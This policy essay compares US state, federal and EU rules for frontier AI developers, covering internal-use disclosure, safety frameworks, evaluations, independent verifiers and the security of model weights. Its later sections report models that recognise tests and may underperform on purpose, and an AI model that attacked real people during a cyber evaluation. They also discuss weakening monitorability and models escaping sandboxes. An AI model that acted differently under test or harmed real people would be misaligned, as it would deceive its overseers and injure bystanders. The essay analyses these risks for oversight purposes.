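California's legislature considered making more of this information public, but late amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, according to a legislative analysis. Large developers instead send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of these assessments, like those in New York. The default is every three months, but developers can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. In New York and under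 the federal bill, the government would have to agree to the change.

These summaries must cover "any assessment" the developer makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum number of assessments, so a developer that does few will have little to send. However, its framework must explain how it assesses these risks, which makes it harder to do no assessments at all.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more public disclosure and suggests that companies could limit the burden by publishing redacted versions of the confidential summaries. It concedes that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider could check, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because the published framework is a written record that others can later hold against the company. That seems too optimistic, because a written record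 deters a company only if somebody eventually discovers the truth, and outsiders are least likely to discover problems with an internal model.

The EU's position is less clear. A model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system for its own use. Purely internal processes are exempt if they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This suggests that a frontier model that employees use every day could be covered before its release. But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An AI company could argue that this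 exclusion covers a model it uses only to develop better models.

The Code of Practice covers some of the gap. Signatories must take into account the models they are developing or using in their frameworks, and each model report must describe how the company has already used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. But the AI Office may not receive the report until the model goes on sale. For a model that stays inside the company, the American summaries are more likely to reach an official in time.

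### Making a company keep to its own framework

When safety frameworks were voluntary, a developer could ignore its own without breaking a law on frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a large developer that breaks a rule in its own framework now violates state law. New York's penalty clause expressly covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

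Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The equivalent ban in the FRONTIER Act's transparency section covers only statements in model reports, and only if the developer makes them knowingly.

This approach lets lawmakers avoid writing technical rules that would soon be out of date. It also penalises companies for being specific. If OpenAI promised in its framework to publish a full assessment of loss of control, failing to do so could break the law, even though the statute requires only summaries. A competitor that had promised only to "consider appropriate disclosures" would not face that risk. Frameworks may therefore get vaguer over time.

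A company can also rewrite its framework. Suppose the developer of Model B has promised not to release a model with dangerous biological skills until an outside team has tested its safeguards. The model turns out to have those skills, and the outside team needs another two months. The company removes the promise from its framework on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday. California's law gives it 30 days from the change to publish the new framework and a justification, which could be that a competitor had released a similar model. The company would have to describe the extent of outside testing in its model report, and it couldn't claim to have kept the old promise. But the law doesn't set a standard for the justification or require the state to approve the change.

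SB 53's 30-day rule applies only to material changes, so companies can make smaller edits without explaining them. *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure the changes that developers don't disclose. SB 53 doesn't define "material". The FRONTIER Act would also give companies 30 days to publish a justification, but the Under Secretary would decide by regulation which changes are material. The Act's minimum requirements would limit how far a company could weaken its framework.

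The Code of Practice has stricter rules. Signatories must record every update in a changelog that explains how and why they changed the framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Once a model is on the market, they must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and identify any occasions when they failed to follow it and the reasons. Most importantly, the framework must remain at least state of the art. The developer of Model B could still remove its promise. The AI Office could then ask whether the weaker framework was good enough to show compliance with the AI Act, though the public might never learn about the exchange.

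## Testing for dangerous capabilities and having the results checked

A safety framework sets limits in advance. The developer then has to test whether each model stays within them, and outsiders need a reason to trust the results. The EU's Code of Practice prescribes a testing procedure and usually requires outside evaluators. California and New York let developers design their own tests. The FRONTIER Act would add yearly audits and, for the biggest companies, continuing assessment by a licensed private body.

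### The EU procedure

Under the European Commission's Code, signatories run light tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. The light tests are often automated, and each company decides in its framework when to run them, for example when training reaches a certain amount of compute. The company must repeat the full assessment if a serious incident, a marked gain in the model's ability or another development undermines its reasons for considering the model safe.

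The company begins the full assessment by listing the large-scale harms its model could cause. The Code requires the list to include four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. One scenario for biological weapons might involve a person with no laboratory training who asks the model how to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. The company works out where the model's help would matter most and uses this to decide what to test. It also gathers other evidence, for example by interviewing experts, reading the scientific literature and checking what rival models can already do.

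The next step is evaluation, for which the Code accepts many methods, including question sets, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In a human uplift study, researchers compare the results of volunteers who use the model with those of volunteers who work without it. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers have a chance of finding unexpected abilities.

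A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. According to a Future of Life Institute (2025) summary of the Code's appendix on testing, signatories must therefore use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. The testers' efforts should match what a plausible attacker could manage. Signatories must also minimise deception by the model during tests, which the Code defines to include recognising a test and underperforming.

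The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give a probability or call the risk "moderate", so the AI Office may struggle to compare different companies' estimates. The company then checks the model against the risk tiers in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, depend at least partly on capabilities, and include one that the model hasn't reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards.

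If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must fix the problem before it goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model. It adds safeguards, restricts or withdraws the model if necessary, and repeats the assessment. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, since the Code does not require the AI Office's approval before a release. The company can submit the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

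Testing continues after release. The company monitors how people use and misuse the model, and gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This right to publish may prove to be one of the Code's more valuable provisions, because most of what the company reports goes only to the AI Office.

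### When the EU requires outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for the full assessment, with two exceptions summarized by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A company doesn't need them if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and failed. It has to justify either exception in the model report.

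The exception for comparable models makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of something already on sale. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, and it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The weakness is that an earlier model already on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the comparison even if it never went through the full procedure, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

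The other exception applies when a company cannot find an evaluator. If only a few organisations can do the work and all are busy, the company can truthfully report that it found nobody and release the model anyway.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and can reach its own conclusions. A fee for a single evaluation probably wouldn't make it dependent. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would find it harder to meet the definition.

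Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with few safeguards. It remains unclear how much access is adequate. Developers typically give outside testers limited access and little time, so testers may miss something they would have found with longer to look. Any reports the evaluators write go to the AI Office with the model report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

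### What the American states ask

California and New York do not prescribe any of these steps. A large developer tests each model against the thresholds in its own framework. It also discloses how far it used outside evaluators, but it may lawfully use none unless it committed to using them in its framework.

A company can change the thresholds it sets for itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers updates to two of the company's thresholds since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and the other for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, such as better knowledge of what makes a weapon hard to build, but the state laws don't require any official to agree to the change.

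Illinois will go further in 2028, when it starts requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit. No federal law requires an outside check, and the only step at the federal level so far is a voluntary promise of audits in the Accord.

### Audits and licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would create two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework had real authority. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving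 it.

An audit of this kind can confirm that a company ran the five tests it promised, but not that five tests were enough. An independent verification organisation (IVO), which only very large developers would need, would decide that. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company used only internally.

| | EU Code: outside evaluator | FRONTIER Act: auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
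|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Signatories, with two exceptions | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | What can the model do, and how dangerous is it? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Timing | During a full assessment | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What the public gets | Possibly a summary from the developer | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

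To get a licence, an organisation would give the Under Secretary of Commerce a plan covering its test methods, its procedure for getting problems fixed, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the whole AI industry. The EU's definition requires only independence from the developer under evaluation. Regulations would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

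The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence in several situations:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it broke its duties under the Act;
- models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

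The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to record in its report any material limit on what it saw. The auditor's position is weaker, because the company could restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises.

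The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording before the government read it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. If new information invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

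If the IVO concluded that a model lacked acceptable safeguards in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. It would have to do so as soon as practicable, and at most 72 hours after reaching that conclusion. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

The bill offers no equally clear remedy for less urgent failures. Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's filters are inadequate but no disaster is imminent. The developer must reply, and it can be fined for not replying or for misrepresenting its plans, but the bill's section on verification sets no penalty for honestly replying that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary could require some corrective action by regulation, and a company would dislike publishing a critical report, but Congress would do better to settle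 the point in the bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that has developed and promoted the idea of independent verification, supports the bill and has asked for such a change. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### What counts as acceptable risk

According to Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO would judge safeguards acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the IVO would have to consider the probability and size of both. Under the EU Code, the developer defines acceptable risk in its framework, justifies that definition to the AI Office, and applies it.

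The two standards can diverge. Suppose researchers test Model B, the larger of the invented company's models from the earlier example, by asking 60 volunteers without laboratory training to attempt ten harmless steps that stand in for making a biological weapon. Half use only the internet, and half also use Model B with its filters switched off. The internet-only group completes three steps on average, and the Model B group completes five. Nobody completes all ten, though two people with Model B complete nine. When the company turns the filters on, red-teamers still get useful answers in 4% of their attempts.

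In the EU, the company checks which of its tiers Model B falls into. Say it has defined a low tier for models that help no more than the internet does, a middle tier for models that help novices complete more steps, and a high tier for models that let a novice complete all ten. Model B is in the middle tier. Under the company's framework, this tier is acceptable if the company filters biological questions, gives unfiltered access only to vetted scientists, and protects the weights from theft.

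The size of the safety margin could change the result. If the company treated any model that took a novice past eight steps as high-tier, Model B would be in that tier because two volunteers completed nine. The company would then have to strengthen the model's safeguards and repeat the assessment before selling it. With a margin of half a step, it could release the model now. The Code requires a margin but lets the company choose its size, so a thin one could stand unless officials at the AI Office notice it and object.

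Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would first ask whether this was a catastrophic risk. Partial help can count if it isn't publicly available and would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The study suggests that Model B provides help that people can't get from the internet. The IVO would then have to weigh the danger against the benefits.

Suppose one IVO estimates that Model B without filters adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, which is an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If medical researchers using Model B are expected to save 200 lives a year, the benefit is 20 times the expected deaths, and the model passes without filters. Another IVO might put the added chance at 1 in 100 and the deaths at a million, for an expected toll of 10,000 a year. Even if the filters cut this in proportion to the red-team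 result, to 400 a year, the model fails.

No test could show which IVO was right. The volunteers' scores are some evidence of how much the model helps, but very little evidence of how many people want to make such a weapon or how many would die. The benefits are also uncertain, and the bill contains no method for comparing lives with money or scientific progress.

The more serious flaw is that the bill compares a model's total benefits with its remaining risk. A sufficiently useful model could pass even if its developer had left out an inexpensive filter that would prevent most of the danger. A better test would be whether the harm a further safeguard would prevent outweighs its cost. The Under Secretary might be able to fix this through the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, though the definition is written into the bill.

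The EU's standard avoids that problem because a model doesn't move to a lower tier by being useful, although the Code does encourage precise safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly damaging biomedical uses. The standard's weakness is that the company with the most to gain from a release also decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object, and because it receives every signatory's full framework, it can see when one company accepts a danger that its competitors don't. The FRONTIER Act has the advantage of giving the judgement to an outsider, but its standard is too easy for a popular model to meet.

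Neither system would necessarily stop Model B on release day. In the EU the company would already have made its decision, and an IVO on a six-month cycle might not report until weeks or months after launch.

### Can paid verifiers be strict?

Supporters of IVOs, such as Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argue that AI is changing so quickly that a law with fixed testing rules would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. The government would set a single public standard and withdraw a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. The case for IVOs has some merit, because several teams with different methods are more likely to find an unexpected danger than one team following a checklist, and private firms can often hire specialists faster than a government department. Fathom takes no corporate donations, including from AI companies, but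 it is defending an approach it helped to create.

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, which could give the IVO a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The FRONTIER Act has direct protections against this for auditors, whose fees can't depend on their findings, but it has no matching clause for IVOs and leaves the subject to the conflict-of-interest regulations. It also sets no limit on changing IVOs, so a developer that received a harsh report could look for a more lenient firm.

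Demand would also be concentrated, because only a handful of companies are likely to reach the bill's top tier. An IVO with three clients might lose a third of its income if one left, and it would know this when it wrote its report. It is hard to see how such a firm could be strongly independent of the AI industry without other work or public money.

The threat of losing its licence would discourage an IVO from being lenient, but it would work slowly. If a lenient IVO passed a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, so the IVO would probably look reliable for a long time. The bill would also protect it from most lawsuits. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct,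 so an IVO that had only been careless would pay nothing, even if the damage ran to billions of dollars.

Without immunity, a single catastrophe could bankrupt any firm in the market, and few insurers or investors would support such a firm. A cap on damages for gross negligence would have kept some of the pressure on firms to be careful.

The best safeguard against leniency may be a less prominent clause that lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the office regularly asked a second IVO to repeat the first one's work, it could catch a lenient verifier before anyone was hurt. The office would need staff and a second qualified firm to do this.

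The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. It added that the field lacks technical standards, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The bill allows for the shortage of assessors by starting the requirement a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The bill also allows up to 180 days for writing the licensing rules, so the first developer might not need an IVO until 18 months or more after enactment.

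A shortage of IVOs would also make the threat of revoking a licence less credible. If only two IVOs had licences and each worked for three developers, revoking one licence would leave half the developers without a verifier, so an official might well tolerate mediocre work.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. It could recommend changes, such as a public fund to pay for assessments, but it couldn't make them. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated most of the objections to paid verifiers, but they have left many of the answers to regulations that haven't been written yet.

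### Models that recognise tests

Even a strict, independent verifier has to rely on tests, and newer models are making tests harder to rely on. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. Such awareness includes recognising tests. This matters most in tests of how a model behaves, such as those that give it a chance to break a rule when it appears to be unobserved. A model may follow the rule because it suspects a test, much as a person may leave an unlocked cash box alone because they suspect a trap, and testers can't easily rule this out.

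Test awareness alone isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests, because a model could show it in every test and still act the same way elsewhere. Its importance depends on how often it changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's own investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in automated behavioural audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, the company did not report in which direction, or how far, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the safety results would still be roughly right if awareness made the model slightly more careful, but misleading if it stopped the model from doing something dangerous.

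Awareness can also distort tests in the opposite direction. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's own cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

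Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, because the model acted on the same belief when the people were real.

Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly on it. Anthropic's August report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but acknowledges that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use a second AI to watch a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder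 to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

This creates problems for both sets of rules. The Code requires signatories to minimise deception during tests, but a company can follow the best current practice and still not know how much deception remains. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. If models learned to recognise all the standard tests, every IVO could lose its licence at once.

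### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Work by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives the best indication so far of what a well-placed outsider can find. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI could automate AI research, which might improve models faster than anyone could test them. The EU Code lists this ability as a possible source of systemic risk, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

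Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very low risk. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

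The next review was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so it had less of a conflict of interest than an IVO would.

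METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main evidence was a benchmark index on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

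In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

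A difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 can determine whether a company's threshold triggers a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The August report therefore understated the acceleration but was not wrong about the immediate danger. Readers of the public version could not discover the understatement because the more candid estimate was in the private version.

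The public can't check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a description of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help its rivals, and a faster race would probably be more dangerous. But a company could also give this reason to protect a commercial lead.

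METR had negotiated the right to publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had taken place, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other people have to trust METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. A sceptic could point to the lower end of METR's range, but neither side can examine the data that would help to settle the argument.

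METR could work at Anthropic because the company allowed it to, and it had to leave most of its best evidence there. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger position. Anthropic could still redact the public copy of the report, but the Under Secretary could read the full version and the supporting material, and could rule on whether the redactions went too far.

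## Protecting model weights and development systems

A developer's tests and safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, look for signs of misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable and Mythos. The developer can't do any of this with a stolen copy that someone runs on their own machines. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has similarly noted that when developers deliberately publish weights, people with their own copy don't have to share data with the developer, which helps hospitals keep records confidential but also makes misuse harder to monitor.

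A thief who copies a model's weights can cheaply retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the copy and may not know that it exists, because copying leaves the original in place. A petty criminal would struggle to run a frontier model, which needs a lot of expensive hardware. A foreign intelligence service could run one and use it for cyberattacks. It could also study the weights to find ways around the safeguards on the version still on sale.

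### Five levels of security

How much security a developer needs depends on who is trying to break in. The usual scale for judging this comes from a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

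| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The top level is very hard to reach. The proposed 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes these attackers' expertise as "years ahead of the public state of the art", so a company would have to defend against techniques its own testers have never seen.

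The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers it intends to stop, but doesn't require any of the numbered levels. It cites the RAND report only as an example of relevant guidance. The attackers must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two groups roughly match SL3. The signatory must also consider its models' current and likely future capabilities. It makes that judgement itself, though the developer of a model with obvious military value would have trouble justifying a goal that ignored foreign states.

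### What the EU Code asks companies to do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code breaks this down into objectives, each with at least one measure to achieve it. A company can use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its model report.

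The company starts by keeping a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights. This can be difficult. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. The company must set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. This encryption can't protect a running model, because the chips need the decrypted weights. The Code therefore calls, where appropriate, for confidential computing, in which the hardware seals off the memory from other software on the machine.

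Companies can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the invented company's Model B has 400 billion parameters in total and stores each in two bytes, so the file is 800 gigabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabyte per second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company capped the connection at one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. The cap would still let through over 100,000 words of ordinary answers every second.

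Against insider threats, the Code lists background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, training in recognising suspicious behaviour, and a review of access permissions at least every six months. It also counts the model itself as a possible insider threat. Companies must check training data for tampering and run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself outside them.

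Companies also have to test their defences by having staff or contractors attack their systems, paying outsiders who find flaws in public-facing ones, and periodically testing the integrity of their staff. They need regular outside reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate, which a confident company could easily misjudge.

A model is exempt from all these measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

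### Security clauses in American and British law

California's SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by outsiders or its own staff, and then do what it described. The law doesn't specify any measures or what kind of attacker to defend against. A company that promised only to encrypt its weights and limit access to authorised employees could comply by doing that. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so this clause doesn't apply to them, even if their weights are just as dangerous.

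The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same clause but could lead to much stricter rules. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks must cover every subject on the bill's list, including the security of weights, so the Under Secretary could require specific controls or protection against specific attackers. An auditor would check each year whether the company had kept its security promises, and the company would have to report any theft of weights to the government.

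The UK has no law on protecting model weights. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime but doesn't require developers to guard against it. Data protection law requires companies to secure personal data. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 impose security duties on essential services, such as energy and water, and on cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces.

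The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in Parliament in November 2025, expands those regulations. As introduced, it adds large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Much of the bill needs further regulations to take effect. It has no category for AI developers, but a developer could still fall within its scope by running a large enough data centre in Britain, and one that rented space in such a data centre would benefit from the operator's duties. The bill mainly aims to keep essential services running, however, and the theft of a model's weights could be disastrous for a developer without interrupting any service.

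### Federal help for willing companies

The US government has also acted without a frontier AI statute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days from 5 June to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American models. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, join companies in mock attacks, and help vet staff and strengthen data centre security. They can also offer technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. The memorandum separately calls for a plan to build highly secure AI computing facilities for national security work.

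This help is valuable, and companies can't easily buy it. A private employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. The NSA also knows far more than any AI company about how states break into networks. The weakness is that the help reaches only "willing" developers, since the memorandum instructs agencies but imposes no duty on a developer that declines.

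### Distillation gets around secure weights

The memorandum also covers "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival opens accounts with an AI company, sends the company's model a large number of carefully chosen questions and trains its own model on the answers. Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop this, because the rival uses only the answers that the company sells. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, so stealing the weights would be worse, but the rival still saves much of the cost of developing the copied abilities itself.

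On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the misuse of accounts, the use of proxy networks and efforts to bypass the American companies' controls.

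The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, which alleged the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. China's embassy called that accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The token counts alone don't establish that. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion could not replace the first stage of training. They could still be very useful later in training, when a fairly small number of good solutions to hard problems can improve a model's reasoning or coding. Distillation plausibly helped these companies considerably, but the token counts don't show how far behind they would be without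 it.

Distillation can also remove safeguards, because a rival can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. In April, the White House warned that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

AI companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, capping their usage, looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers. A university lab that sends a model 100,000 test questions, for example, looks a lot like a distiller. The security clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't require any of these measures, because they cover only the modification or transfer of weights.

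### The October 2026 cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint. Staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but cameras nearby had recorded the engineer close to it about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. The recorder's contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The complaint is an allegation, and the engineer is presumed innocent.

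OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But executives may discuss plans and research methods that are valuable in themselves. A newer RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some technical insights, and identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak. A developer could follow every measure in the Code for protecting stored weights and still lose this kind of information through a listening device in a meeting room.

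Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. They reached salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said the startup hadn't reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

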